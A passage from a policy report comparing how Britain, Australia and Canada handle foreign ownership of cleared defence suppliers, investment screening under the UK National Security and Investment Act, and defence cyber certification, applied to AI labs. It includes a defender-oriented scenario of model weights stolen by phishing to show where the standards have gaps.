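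The best-documented remedy is to exclude the parent from the subsidiary's classified material instead of clearing the parent. Under the archived manual, exclusion required three documents: a resolution exempting the parent, a non-disclosure certificate, and a resolution by the subsidiary's board noting the parent's exclusion and denying it access. The exclusion took effect only when the department formally approved it.

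Government officials could also exclude individual senior officials of a firm, for example to keep contracts running after a takeover, but not normally the president or chief executive. Neither manual mentions proxy agreements, an American remedy in which approved citizens exercise the foreign owner's voting rights. The current text refers only to "certain measures", so a firm could propose a proxy, but officials would not have to accept it.

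Both the program and the department that needs the work must find the remaining risk acceptable. If the program decides, at its sole discretion, that nothing can reduce the risk enough, it declares the firm ineligible.

### One company in three countries

Suppose a software company listed in New York wholly owns subsidiaries in Bristol, Canberra and Ottawa, and each subsidiary wants to keep SECRET files on its premises. The government of another country owns 8% of the parent company through its sovereign wealth fund, which has no seat on the parent's board.

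The American parent clearly has the power to direct its Bristol subsidiary, so ISAC must assess whether the parent might use that power against British interests. The subsidiary appoints a six-member board with three British residents, including the chair.

It is less clear whether the 5% rule applies to the fund, because the rule refers to the supplier's stock and the fund owns shares only in the parent. But the British definition covers indirect power, and ISAC must consider any foreign government that owns even part of the supplier, so the subsidiary would be unwise to leave the fund off its forms. Clearance seems quite likely if the fund is passive and its government is friendly, but ISAC could refuse if that government has a record of spying on Britain.

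Even without the fund, the Canberra subsidiary would have to answer "yes" to several questions, because its parent holds 100% of its shares and controls appointments. The parent may also provide most of its revenue, since head offices pay many local offices for their work. The fund's 8% is below the numerical thresholds, but it would appear on the ownership chart if the chart went far enough up, and the subsidiary could describe it under "any other factors". The subsidiary would most likely receive membership with a FOCI rating that contract managers can see, though officials could still limit or refuse membership in the national interest.

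In Canada, the fund's nationality could decide the case before officials consider anything else. A Norwegian fund would probably cause no difficulty, because Norway is in NATO. A fund from a country outside NATO that has no security agreement with Canada might make the subsidiary ineligible, even though the fund has no say in how the company operates.

The result depends on how far officials trace ownership. Form guidance from Public Services and Procurement Canada (2022) measures ownership by voting rights or by the market value of shares, again without a minimum. But it defines a parent company as one that owns or controls a controlling interest. If officials trace only controlling interests, they would stop at the American company and ignore the fund. Canada also reviews foreign investments separately, and Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Guidelines on the National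 Security Review of Investments* subject state-owned investors to enhanced scrutiny whatever the value of the investment.

Even if the Ottawa subsidiary passes, its American parent must hold its own clearance or accept exclusion from the classified files. The program and the department placing the contract again decide whether exclusion is enough.

A later reorganisation could reopen all three cases. Suppose the parent moves its overseas subsidiaries under a new holding company in Ireland to save tax. No outsider gains any power, but each subsidiary has a new direct owner. The Bristol subsidiary must report the change and go through the checks again, and the Canberra one faces an updated assessment. The consequences could be more serious in Ottawa, because Ireland is outside NATO and the subsidiary's eligibility might depend on whether Canada has a suitable security agreement with Ireland.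 Fasken advises companies to talk to the Canadian program before making even a routine tax change, and says advance notice is mandatory.

### Dependence on lenders, customers and cloud providers

These tests may concentrate too much on shares and boards. A foreign bank that can call in a firm's loan, or a foreign customer that provides most of its income, may have more influence than an investor with 8% of its shares. An AI lab may depend even more on the cloud company that rents it computing power.

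The definitions are broad enough to cover a lender with a contractual veto over major decisions, because the veto gives it power to decide matters affecting the firm's management, even if it has never used it. It is less clear whether they cover a large customer, which cannot give the firm orders but may have almost as much influence by threatening to leave. Officials would have to decide whether that amounts to indirect power.

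Australia has the best answer to the objection because its questionnaire directly covers foreign debts, revenue and contracts. Its definition of a foreign person also includes companies in which a foreign corporation holds a substantial interest, so a contract to rent computers from the Australian subsidiary of an American cloud provider would count as foreign. A lab that earned $100 million last year would have to declare a $30 million computing contract with that subsidiary. It would also have to declare an agreement that involves no money, such as a research partnership.

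The questions could still miss some foreign influence. The contracts question covers only agreements made in the last financial year, so it could miss a long computing deal signed earlier, unless the remaining payments exceeded 20% of the lab's net worth. The thresholds also measure money, which is a poor guide to dependence, because a cheap piece of foreign software could be impossible to replace. The online application asks about cloud software, but in its cyber security section, where officials may be thinking more about hacking than about control of the company.

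The objection applies more strongly to the published British rules. None of the five factors mentions debts, customers or suppliers, although "the nature and extent" of foreign influence could include them. The specific reporting duties concern shares, directors and appointments. Only the general duty to report any change that may affect a supplier's security status would cover a large foreign loan, and the supplier's managers might not realise that a loan counts.

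Canada's archived manual covered foreign debts, income and contracts, but the current manual's section on foreign influence doesn't mention them. Officials can probably still ask about them, since a firm that refuses to give complete information can lose its clearance. An applicant reading the current manual would have little warning of these questions.

Even if officials discover that a firm depends on a foreign supplier, the published remedies do not help much. Excluding a parent company from classified files or appointing more local directors does not reduce a firm's reliance on a foreign cloud provider. A lab that rents all its computing from one such provider could offer to do its classified work on its own isolated machines. That would protect the files, but the lab would still rely on the provider for the rest of its business.

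## Investment screening: the UK National Security and Investment Act

The foreign-ownership tests in the clearance programs do not apply when an investor buys a large stake in a British company that has never sought a clearance. Such deals fall under a separate law, the *National Security and Investment Act 2021* (NSI Act), which took effect in January 2022. It lets ministers review, impose conditions on, block or unwind an acquisition that could harm national security, whether the buyer is British or foreign. A Cabinet Office minister makes the decisions, and the department's Investment Security Unit handles the cases.

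### Which deals the government can review

Under the Act, a buyer gains control of a company when its shareholding or share of voting rights rises from 25% or less to more than 25%, from 50% or less to more than 50%, or from below 75% to 75% or more. An investor that goes from 26% to 49% therefore crosses no new threshold.

A smaller stake can also count if it lets the investor materially influence the company's policy. The UK Government's *Notices of final orders under the National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2022), a running list of decisions, includes orders on a 24.5% stake in the telecoms group BT and a 12.93% stake in Paragraf, which makes graphene electronics.

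The Act can cover a company that is from the UK, in the UK or connected to it, according to the UK Government's *National Security and Investment Act guidance on acquisitions* (2023). Selling to British customers may be enough to connect a foreign company to the UK.

Some buyers must notify the government and wait for approval before they complete a deal. This requirement applies when a buyer crosses one of the percentage thresholds in a company that does specified work in any of 17 areas of the economy, including AI, defence, data infrastructure and critical suppliers to government. *The National Security and Investment Act 2021 (Notifiable Acquisition)* regulations (2021) define the work in 17 schedules and cover it only if the company does it in the UK.

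Ministers can also "call in" other deals for review, including purchases of assets such as land, equipment and valuable information. A sale or exclusive licence of model weights could therefore qualify. Buyers do not have to notify the government of asset deals, but it does examine some of them. In August 2026, it published a decision on Lace Lithography's proposed acquisition of a chip-making method from the University of Birmingham (Cabinet Office, 2026).

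Ministers can normally call in a deal until five years after completion or six months after they learn of it, whichever comes first. The five-year limit does not apply if the buyer was required to notify the government and did not. A buyer with no duty to notify can do so voluntarily to find out early whether ministers object.

### From notification to final order

Once the Investment Security Unit accepts a notification as complete, it has 30 working days to clear the deal or call it in. A call-in starts a further 30 working days of assessment. Ministers can add 45 more, and can extend the review again if the buyer agrees, according to White & Case's *UK FDI* (2026). The clock stops whenever the unit formally asks for information.

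The actual wait is longer than these limits suggest. Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* gives an average of 11 working days just to accept a mandatory notification, up from seven the year before. For deals that ended in a final order, the median time from receipt to decision was 122 working days, nearly six months. An AI start-up that needed the investment to pay for computing power might struggle to wait that long.

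After a call-in, the government either clears the acquisition or issues a final order, a binding decision that imposes conditions on the acquisition, blocks it or unwinds it. White & Case lists conditions on physical, personnel and information security, and duties to tell the government before taking certain actions. Katten (2026) also lists restrictions on transferring intellectual property or data. If ministers were worried about a lab's new investor, they could presumably bar that investor from accessing the lab's model weights and training code.

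If a buyer completes a notifiable acquisition without approval, the acquisition is void, though the buyer can apply afterwards to have it validated. The buyer may also have committed a criminal offence and risks a fine of up to £10 million or 5% of turnover, whichever is higher. The government has never imposed such a fine for failing to notify. In 2025–26 it identified 42 possible offences, and in each case accepted assurances that the buyer would not repeat the mistake. For now, the more serious risk for an investor is probably discovering years later that it never legally owned its shares.

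### No general duty to keep technology secure

The Act's long title limits it to risks "arising from the acquisition of control" over certain entities and assets. A lab whose owners stay the same has no duty under the Act to protect its model weights. The Act does not cover theft of the weights either, because a thief who copies them acquires no legal right or interest in them.

A final order can cover property that the industrial security programs do not, including a lab's own commercial models. Ministers could attach security conditions to those models only after a deal that changed control of the lab. The conditions would have to be necessary and proportionate to the risk from that deal, so ministers could not use a harmless investment to impose a general security standard on the lab.

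### The 2025–26 figures

The government received 1,324 notifications between April 2025 and March 2026, up from 1,143 the year before, according to the Cabinet Office's *Investment screening powers protect national security and support growth* (2026). It reviewed 1,220 and called in 54 of them (4.4%) for a full review. It also called in six deals that nobody had notified. Ministers made nine final orders, one of which blocked a deal. They cleared 44 called-in deals in the same year, so even deals that faced a full review usually went ahead without conditions.

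The table shows how acquirers associated with three countries fared. The American share of call-ins comes from *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict*, from the defence think tank RUSI. The other figures come from *It's that time of the year again* (Mitchell, Daniel and colleagues, 2026). One deal can involve several countries, so the columns add up to more than the total.

| Country associated with acquirer | Share of accepted notifications | Share of call-ins | Final orders, out of nine |
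|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 72% | 52% | 5 |
| United States | 28% | 23% | 2 |
| China | 2% | 30% | 3 |

Roughly calculated, Chinese-linked acquirers accounted for about 18 call-ins and only about 25 notifications, while American-linked acquirers accounted for about 14 call-ins and well over 300 notifications. The rules are the same for every nationality, but a Chinese investor in a British AI company should expect a full review, and an American investor probably won't face one.

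Few of the year's interventions seem to have concerned AI. According to Clifford Chance, ministers called in deals associated with every one of the 17 areas except synthetic biology, so at least one was associated with AI. But the firm does not list AI among the areas associated with the nine final orders. Five of those orders involved advanced materials and three involved data infrastructure.

### What counts as an AI company

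The AI schedule, which dates from 2021, covers a company that researches AI, or develops or produces goods, software or technology that use it, for at least one of three purposes:

- identifying or tracking objects, people or events;
- advanced robotics; or
- cyber security.

A company that makes facial recognition software clearly falls within this list. A frontier lab probably does too if its UK staff work on models that recognise objects in pictures or defend computer networks. A lab whose London office only studied how to make a chatbot write better prose might fall outside it. The government wrote the schedule before general-purpose models became central to the industry. A test based on purpose fits these models badly because one model can serve all three purposes and many others.

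In July 2025 the government proposed a rewrite that would drop companies that only use off-the-shelf AI as an internal tool. It would also add the development of AI systems in certain cases, including where the work creates or improves AI capabilities. Some respondents thought this was still too broad. Suggestions included adding a threshold based on computing power and limiting the part on testing to sensitive work, such as safety and security tests of frontier models.

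In March 2026, the government decided to refocus the schedule on companies that create or modify AI systems themselves (*National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* consultation outcome, 2026). The schedule will exclude routine business use of AI, the use of licensed third-party systems, and some routine modification and testing. The government also said it would reconsider which kinds of testing bear directly on national security. The result could determine whether the schedule covers a small firm that evaluates frontier models.

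Law firms, including Goodwin in *UK National Security and Investment Regime* (2026), have mostly described this as a narrowing, and it is one for a bank that uses a chatbot. But the government was describing changes to its own 2025 proposals, which had added AI development to the schedule, so a lab that trains models could be more clearly covered than it is today.

The data infrastructure schedule will expand to cover all data centres run by third parties, along with certain cloud and managed service providers. Respondents asked for a minimum size, but the government refused because a small data centre can be critical and one buyer could accumulate many small ones. If a frontier lab rented space in a British data centre, a change in the data centre's ownership could therefore need approval even if the lab's ownership had not changed.

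None of these changes appears to be in force. In the Cabinet Office's *Updates to the National Security and Investment Act 20221* (2026), the minister said he would lay the regulations before Parliament "in due course". In July 2026 the government still only intended to lay them, and in late September RUSI described the changes as subject to secondary legislation. Until Parliament approves the regulations, the 2021 schedules still apply.

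### Suppliers with a Facility Security Clearance

A company that holds a Facility Security Clearance counts as a critical supplier to government, so a buyer that crosses a percentage threshold must notify the government of the deal even if the company does no work covered by the AI schedule. The 2021 regulations still use the old name, "List X accreditation". The amendments will replace it with "Facility Security Clearance" and add a requirement to have Industry Personnel Security Assurance.

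The amended schedule will also cover certain services to listed government bodies at levels below SECRET, including some work likely to generate OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE data. A lab with no clearance could be covered if it sells an AI service to a ministry. The government regards this change as a clarification because companies that do such work already fall under the data infrastructure schedule.

An investor in a cleared lab would face two separate checks, one under the Act and one under the Ministry of Defence's 5% reporting rule for foreign holdings. Approval under one does not guarantee approval under the other. A prospective buyer also needs to know about the lab's clearance to work out whether it must notify the government, but British clearances are secret, so the lab would presumably need officials' permission to disclose it.

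### Final orders on AI-related technology

In July 2022 ministers stopped the University of Manchester from licensing know-how for its SCAMP-5 and SCAMP-7 vision sensors to a company in Beijing. This was one of the earliest final orders under the Act and one of the closest to AI. The sensors process images on the chip itself, which helps a robot or drone react quickly. The deal involved no sale of shares, so the case shows that the Act can stop a transfer of research as well as a takeover. The government later varied the order.

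More recent orders show the conditions ministers set when they approve a buyer. When QD Oxford bought Oxford Nanoscience in 2025, the government required the buyer to continue manufacturing in the UK and supplying from there, according to RUSI. The government was concerned that Britain might lose assured access to an important capability. A similar condition for an AI lab might require a new owner to keep a research team in London or continue serving British government users.

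Ministers also issued a final order that year allowing IonQ, an American quantum computing company, to buy Oxford Ionics with conditions. The only deal they prohibited in 2025–26 was a Chinese-backed purchase of assets from Versarien, an advanced materials company. An American buyer of a leading British AI company might reasonably expect conditional approval, as IonQ received.

The government can also undo a completed deal. In 2024 it ordered FTDI Holding to sell its 80.2% stake in Future Technology Devices International, a Glasgow chip designer. In July 2026 it published another final order, *Acquisition of an 80.2% shareholding in Future Technology Devices International Limited* (Cabinet Office, 2026), covering the next buyer, Willow Vision.

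### An investor goes from 20% to 26%

Suppose an investment fund buys shares that raise its stake in an American AI lab from 20% to 26%. The lab sells subscriptions to British customers and wholly owns a London subsidiary whose researchers develop image-recognition models.

The fund has crossed the 25% threshold in the American parent. The parent's British sales probably give it a sufficient connection to the UK, so ministers could call in the deal even though both the fund and the parent are foreign.

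Whether the fund must notify depends on which company does the work in London. If the parent employs the researchers directly, it carries on a listed AI activity in the UK, and the fund must notify and wait for approval. If the subsidiary employs them and does all the British work, the fund probably has no duty to notify, because the Act traces shareholdings down a corporate chain only through majority stakes and the fund holds just 26% of the parent. If the fund later raised its stake above 50%, it would indirectly hold the subsidiary's shares and would have to notify.

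A cautious fund might notify voluntarily anyway, because ministers could otherwise call in the deal later. That would be especially awkward if the fund had already appointed directors and seen the lab's research. If the fund had to notify and did not, the purchase would be void under British law. It is unclear how much that would matter to an American court deciding who owned shares in an American company, but few large investors would want to take the risk.

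How well the lab protects its models makes no difference in this example. If the fund stopped at 24% and gained no real influence over the lab, the Act would not apply to its purchase.

### The dispute over breadth and predictability

Business groups and law firms mostly complain that the Act covers too many harmless deals. Mitchell and colleagues put the number of UK notifications at almost four times Germany's. Clifford Chance notes that only 0.4% of notified deals ended in a final order. *UK investment screening* (2026), from the UK Parliament's science office (POST), also found evidence that screening covers low-risk activity and adds costs.

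A low intervention rate does not prove that the rules are too broad, since officials may have to review many ordinary deals to find a few dangerous ones, and some buyers may abandon a bad deal because they expect scrutiny. But the rules do impose costs. Reed Smith objected that the government's estimates assumed small companies would have no legal costs, although most companies need a lawyer to tell them whether they fall within the schedules. The firm wanted a minimum deal size. Without one, a start-up raising a modest sum could spend a noticeable part of it on advice.

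The planned reforms will do little to change this. The government estimates that the new schedules could bring between 10 fewer and 35 more notifications a year, against a current total of more than 1,300 (Taylor Wessing, 2026). A separate plan to exempt internal reorganisations might have a larger effect, particularly for multinational labs that often rearrange their subsidiaries.

Other critics accept the need for screening but want to change how it works. Paul, Weiss' *UK Parliament calls for a new approach to economic security* describes a November 2025 proposal by MPs for a fast track for investors from allied countries. This would help most American investors in AI, but it would also make nationality a formal factor in a system that ministers present as neutral. *Foreign direct investment and national security regimes*, by the financial services lobby group TheCityUK, proposes removing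 the criminal penalties and making unapproved deals voidable instead of automatically void.

The evidence on predictability is mixed. TheCityUK's *New research* (2025) describes the British system as comparatively predictable for investors. In the government's consultation, 78% of respondents said they understood what makes a call-in or final order more likely, up from 63% in 2023. But the consultation drew only 41 responses, a large share of them from lawyers, so the result is weak evidence of how well a typical AI founder understands the rules.

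The screening system has been stable, according to Dan Spacie's September 2026 commentary for RUSI. Officials called in 4.4%, 4.5% and 4.4% of reviewed notifications in three successive years, and outright prohibitions have been rare since the first full year, when there were five. Spacie finds it much harder to predict which technologies Andy Burnham's new government will decide Britain must control. He notes that political concern about dependence on American technology has grown since President Trump's re-election, while the Treasury and other departments have pressed for more foreign investment.

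This uncertainty matters more for AI than for established defence work. A buyer of a defence manufacturer can study years of published orders, but an AI investor can learn little from the deals that ministers examined and cleared, because the government need not publish anything about a deal unless it makes a final order. A stable call-in rate would not help the investor either if ministers decided that frontier AI had become too important to leave under foreign control.

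The new government has shown little sign so far of a sudden change in investment screening. In October 2026 it published a final order on the *Acquisition of a 100% shareholding in Truflo Marine Limited* (Cabinet Office, 2026) by the American company Fairbanks Morse Defense. But American buyers also received final orders under earlier governments, and naval suppliers are a traditional subject of these reviews. The first large deal involving a frontier lab would be a better test of the government's intentions.

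### Investment review in Australia and Canada

Australia screens foreign investors under the Foreign Acquisitions and Takeovers Act 1975. The Treasurer decides, with advice from the Foreign Investment Review Board. A foreign investor must get approval before taking a direct interest, usually 10% or more, in a "national security business", whatever the price. That category includes some companies that hold classified information or develop critical technology for defence, but it does not list AI separately. A commercial lab with no defence work might therefore fall outside the national security filing rule, although other filing rules apply to larger deals and to foreign governments. The Treasurer can also call in certain deals that were not notified for up to ten years, twice as long as in Britain. Australian-owned buyers would normally face no such review, whereas Britain's notification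 rules also cover domestic buyers.

Canada reviews foreign investments under the Investment Canada Act. The federal cabinet can block a deal, attach conditions or order the investor to sell. National security reviews have no minimum price or percentage, so even a small stake can be reviewed, and the government's guidelines list AI as a sensitive technology. Amendments passed in 2024 provide for advance filing in sectors that the government lists in regulations, partly to cover minority investors who would gain access to important non-public technical information along with a board seat or similar rights. For an AI lab, such access is arguably a better test than a 25% shareholding, because an investor with 10% of the shares and access to the model weights could do more harm than one with 30% and no access.

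## Cyber security certification for defence suppliers

The United Kingdom, Australia and Canada have separate cyber security rules for defence suppliers to address theft over the internet, which ownership checks and investment reviews do little to prevent. These rules mainly cover a firm's ordinary computers. Systems that hold classified material must meet further requirements.

The American equivalent is the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which tests whether defence contractors protect sensitive government information. Its Level 2 follows SP 800-171, a standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Canadian scheme follows CMMC closely, the British one borrows from the same NIST standard, and the Australian one uses a much shorter list of controls.

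### United Kingdom

The Ministry of Defence applies its rules through the Cyber Security Model, now in its fourth version. According to the ministry's *Cyber Security Model* page, officials first assign a contract a cyber risk level from 0 to 3. Each bidder then completes an online questionnaire about its security and learns its score immediately. A bidder that falls short can still compete if it submits a Cyber Improvement Plan with dates for closing the gaps, and an agreed plan becomes part of the contract. The winner repeats the questionnaire every year. It must also assess the risk of each subcontract, and its subcontractors must do the same for theirs.

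Version 4 of the Cyber Security Model (CSM) took effect on 3 December 2025, under the UK Ministry of Defence's *Implementation of CSM (v4) and revocation of Interim measures* (2025). In the same notice, the ministry brought back the annual questionnaires it had paused in June 2021, so some suppliers may have gone more than four years without one.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Cyber Security Standard for Suppliers* (Defence Standard 05-138, issue 4, 2024) lists three controls at Level 0, 101 at Level 1, 138 at Level 2 and 143 at Level 3. The Level 0 controls are Cyber Essentials (a government-backed certificate in basic security), compliance with data protection law, and a general duty to build resilient systems. Most of the work therefore comes at Level 1. Level 3 has only five more controls than Level 2, and round-the-clock monitoring is probably the most important difference.

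Earlier versions of the model focused on the UK Ministry of Defence's own information. Version 4 covers the whole firm, although the ministry's *Update to DEFSTAN 05-138 (Issue 4) covering narrative* (2026) clarified in March that this means its "business-critical operations". These are the activities and systems whose loss or compromise would materially harm the firm's ability to operate. Each firm decides which of its operations are business-critical and has to justify its choice. The controls protect any data the firm needs for those operations, "irrespective of ownership".

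The clearance programs mostly don't cover a firm's own property, but this standard should cover an AI lab's weights and the machines that store them, because the lab could hardly operate without its models. This should be true even if the ministry never gave the lab any files. However, the standard applies to one legal entity at a time. If a London subsidiary has the contract and its American parent has the weights, the subsidiary's compliance would not automatically extend to the parent.

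The questionnaire is a self-assessment. In May 2025 the ministry and IASME, a certification company, launched Defence Cyber Certification (DCC) as an independent check. IASME's *Frequently Asked Questions* page says that private certification bodies assess firms at every level by reviewing their written answers and evidence, then checking a random sample of what they actually do. A certificate lasts three years, but the firm must confirm each year that it still meets the controls. A firm that wants a higher level needs a complete new assessment.

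Any organisation can apply for a DCC certificate, including a foreign company or one with no defence work. A lab could therefore get one without a sponsor and show it to commercial customers. It could do neither with a Facility Security Clearance. The scope of the assessment would matter as much as the level, because a customer would want to know whether the certificate covered the lab's training cluster. In Defence Digital's *Building cyber resilience in the UK one step at a time* (2026), a security leader at a defence contractor advises firms to settle the scope first, because everything else depends on it.

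DEFCON 658, the cyber security clause in defence contracts, requires suppliers to meet the standard. Under the UK Ministry of Defence's *Use of Defence Cyber Certification (DCC) as assurance of control requirements* (2026), buyers must accept a valid DCC certificate at the required level or above as proof that a supplier has the necessary controls. The ministry still requires certified suppliers to complete the full questionnaire, which largely repeats the certification questions, so for now certification gives the ministry better evidence but saves suppliers little paperwork.

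A tender can require DCC, but it is not compulsory for every supplier. In Defence Digital's *One Year of Defence Cyber Certification* (2026), the ministry's director of cyber defence, Eleanor Fairford, says she has asked all industry partners to reach Level 0 by 31 December 2026. The ministry expects Level 0 to become a baseline for suppliers. Level 0 has only three controls, so buyers will learn very little from it about how a firm would cope with a foreign intelligence service.

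### Australia

Members of the Defence Industry Security Program (DISP) must meet the Essential Eight at Maturity Level 2. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, wrote this list of controls:

- patch applications;
- patch operating systems;
- use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password;
- restrict administrative privileges;
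- allow only approved programs to run;
- restrict Microsoft Office macros, small programs inside documents that attackers often exploit;
- turn off risky features in browsers and other everyday software; and
- make regular backups.

The maturity levels measure how thoroughly a firm applies all eight. Level 2, which sits below Level 3, is meant to counter attackers a little more skilled and persistent than those who rely on common tools. DISP requires Level 2 of every member, from an Entry-level software company to a firm cleared for TOP SECRET, though the TOP SECRET firm also needs accredited networks for its classified work.

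A private assessor issues Britain's certificate, whereas in Australia members answer a cyber questionnaire and the Department of Defence assesses them itself. A firm that falls short of Level 2 writes a Maturity Action Plan for reaching it. Under the conditional pathway that the department introduced in 2026, an applicant can join before completing this plan. Existing members that have submitted a plan and are waiting for a cyber assessment can also get a 12-month extension.

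A supplier would hardly be at fault for missing a deadline while it waited for an assessor, but a contract manager buying an AI service might need to ask for the supplier's action plan and check which of the eight controls are missing.

Because the requirement covers only the corporate systems used to correspond with Defence, it might not reach a lab's training cluster.

### Canada

Canada's scheme is the newest and the least complete. In April 2026 the government introduced Level 1 of the Canadian Program for Cyber Security Certification (CPCSC) and said it would require this level in selected defence contracts from that summer (Government of Canada, 2026). The program protects sensitive but unclassified contract information (Government of Canada, *Canadian Program for Cyber Security Certification*, 2026).

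At Level 1, a supplier assesses itself every year and attests that it meets 13 controls. The Government of Canada's *How to meet Level 1 cyber security certification requirements* page offers an optional online tool for this. A supplier needs the attestation by the time it wins the contract, not when it bids. Level 2 will have 98 controls, according to ISA Cybersecurity's *The CPCSC Is Live*, and accredited outside assessors will check them. At Level 3, the Department of National Defence is expected to do the assessment itself.

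The controls come from ITSP.10.171, a Canadian Centre for Cyber Security standard. Fasken's *Phase 1 launch of the cyber security certification program for Canadian defence* (2025) reports that the standard has "no substantial technical differences" from NIST SP 800-171. According to a Government of Canada evaluation, the program followed the announcement of CMMC and uses Canadian versions of the American controls.

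The two schemes still differ, because the Canadian standard follows the third revision of SP 800-171 and CMMC Level 2 follows the second, which has 110 requirements. A company that has prepared for one should find most of the other familiar, but would have to compare the two sets of requirements item by item.

The timetable has slipped. In May 2025, Fasken expected some contracts to require the higher levels that autumn and the Level 3 controls to follow in spring 2026. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Evaluation of the Canadian Program for Cyber Security Certification* described a rollout lasting through 2027. Levels 2 and 3 are still under development, according to the Government of Canada's *Additional information and support for suppliers about cyber security* page. *Canadian cybersecurity program to align with CMMC framework*, by the software company PreVeil, gives spring 2027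 for the first Level 2 contracts and April 2027 or later for Level 3.

An AI lab bidding for Canadian defence work in late 2026 would therefore need, at most, its own declaration that it meets 13 controls. If it stored protected or classified files, inspectors from the separate Contract Security Program would also have to approve the computers that held them.

### Whether one country accepts another's certificate

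| | United Kingdom | Australia | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Defence Standard 05-138, issue 4 | Essential Eight | ITSP.10.171 |
| Levels | 0 to 3, with 3 to 143 controls | Maturity Level 2 for all members | 1 to 3, with 13 controls at Level 1 |
| Systems covered | The firm's business-critical operations | Corporate systems used to correspond with Defence | Systems that handle sensitive contract information |
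| Who assesses | The firm; a private body for DCC | The firm, then Defence | The firm at Level 1; outside assessors at Level 2 |
| Contract requirement | Meet the contract's level or agree an improvement plan | Keep DISP membership, where the contract requires it | Level 1 by contract award, in selected contracts |
| Position in late 2026 | In force; suppliers asked to get Level 0 certificates by 31 December | In force; applicants may join with unfinished plans | Only Level 1 available |
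| Accepts a foreign certificate as full proof | No | No published route | No published route |

IASME tells applicants that no other certificate directly satisfies the British controls, although they can use evidence from other schemes. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Mapping document* shows where the controls overlap with SP 800-171 and with ISO 27001, a widely used commercial standard. A lab with a CMMC certificate could probably reuse many of its records but would still need a British assessor.

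The ministry is also wary of foreign checks on British suppliers. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Compliance with Cyber Security Requirements from Other Nations* (2021) covers foreign contracts that require suppliers to report on their cyber security or let foreign officials inspect their networks. Suppliers must warn the customer that British rules may prevent this, and tell the ministry if the customer refuses to change the contract. The notice applies mainly to systems that suppliers use for the ministry's work. Its stated reason is sovereignty, since another government could otherwise gain access to a network that holds British defence data.

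The notice was meant to be temporary. It described talks on mutual recognition with Britain's Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and said further advice would follow when the talks ended. The Ministry of Defence still listed it as a current instruction in December 2026, so the talks have probably not produced a general agreement.

Australia is more accommodating of American requirements. The Australian Department of Defence's August *Industry Engagement Update* (2026) warns that CMMC can bind a company through its contracts even if it does all the work in Australia. It invites companies to get in touch if they are considering applying for a grant for certification costs. An Australian supplier to an American defence firm may therefore have to satisfy both CMMC and the Essential Eight.

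The American scheme is itself uncertain. On 13 July 2026 the US government announced a 60-day pause to CMMC's second phase, due to start on 10 November. Cummings (2026), in *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review*, says the decision suspended the November deadline for outside certification at Level 2 and that a task force will look for ways to reduce the cost. Existing security obligations continued during the pause.

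Canada has the best prospects of American recognition because its standard is close to the American one, and keeping Canadian firms' access to foreign contracts is one of the program's aims. But the American rule for sensitive work relies on outside assessors, and Canada does not yet have any for its own scheme. An agreement would be easier to justify once Canada's Level 2 is running.

### A stolen password and two terabytes of weights

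Suppose an attacker tricks an engineer at a British AI lab into typing her password into a fake login page. The attacker signs in remotely, reaches the lab's training cluster and copies two terabytes of model weights to a rented server. The cluster is in Britain and covered by the lab's DCC certificate. The table shows the main controls the attacker would face at each certification level, and each level adds to the one before.

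| DCC level | Could stop the login | Could stop or slow the copying | Would record or reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Multi-factor authentication on cloud services, under Cyber Essentials | Basic firewalls | Nothing specific |
| 1 | Multi-factor authentication for remote connections | Minimum necessary access for each account; a list of approved outside systems | Logs kept for 12 months and reviewed weekly |
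| 2 | Multi-factor authentication on all critical or sensitive systems; checks on devices | Tools that monitor and restrict the use of websites and email | Logs protected from deletion; yearly tests of whether data can leak out |
| 3 | Automated account management | No major addition | Monitoring at all hours |

At Level 1, the password alone should not be enough to get in. But a good fake login page can also capture the second proof, such as a six-digit code, and pass it on before it expires. The standard does not require a method that resists this. If the attacker has taken over the engineer's laptop while she is signed in, the lab's systems may detect nothing wrong with the login or the device.

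Once inside, the attacker has the same access as the employee. The rule on minimum access would help if she worked on the lab's website. It would help much less if she trained models, because she would need to read the weights to do her job.

The list of approved outside systems is probably the best defence at Level 1, since an attacker's server would not be on it. But AI engineers routinely move large files to and from cloud storage, and if the lab has approved an entire storage provider, an attacker could open an account there and send the weights to it. The yearly leak tests at Level 2 cover hidden channels as well as authorised ones, so a good tester might find this gap before an attacker does.

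A thief could copy two terabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in about four and a half hours, so a weekly log review might not find the theft until days after it ended. Level 1 requires some monitoring of security events, but the lab sets the frequency. At Level 3, someone is watching at all hours and could cut the connection before the copying finished, if they could distinguish the theft from the cluster's normal traffic.

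Australia's Essential Eight might do better at the first step, because Maturity Level 2 requires phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication, such as a physical security key that will not work on a fake site. But if the training cluster is outside the scope of DISP, the lab would not have to use such keys there. It would still benefit if its engineers used the same login for email and the cluster. None of the eight controls is aimed at data leaving the network, so they would do little more to stop an attacker who got past the login.

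In Canada, the lab would have attested to its 13 basic controls with no outside check. Level 2 should add stronger authentication, logging and traffic monitoring, as SP 800-171 does. But these controls are meant to protect the government's information, which a lab could keep on a separate system from its commercial weights.

### What the standards leave out

None of the three schemes limits how much data can leave a network. Britain's list of approved destinations controls only where data goes. With a cap of ten megabits per second, copying the same two terabytes would take more than 18 days, so even a lab that read its logs once a week would have at least two chances to notice. A cap is more practical for weights than for most secrets because weight files are very large and the answers a model sends to its users are small.

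The schemes also do not require protected accelerators, which are AI chips that keep weights encrypted in memory while the model runs. The British standard covers stored data and data in transit, but an ordinary chip works on decrypted weights during training or use, and an attacker with enough control of the machine can read them.

Insiders with legitimate access are even harder to stop. Had the engineer decided to steal the weights herself, every login check would have let her in. British suppliers at Level 1 must check employees' backgrounds, separate sensitive duties, ban unauthorised removable drives and give staff a way to report suspicious behaviour. From Level 2 they must also have tools that monitor and restrict the use of drives, email and outside websites. DISP members need an insider threat program. But no scheme specifically requires a second person to approve a bulk copy of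 the weights. That requirement would force a dishonest engineer to find an accomplice or deceive a colleague.

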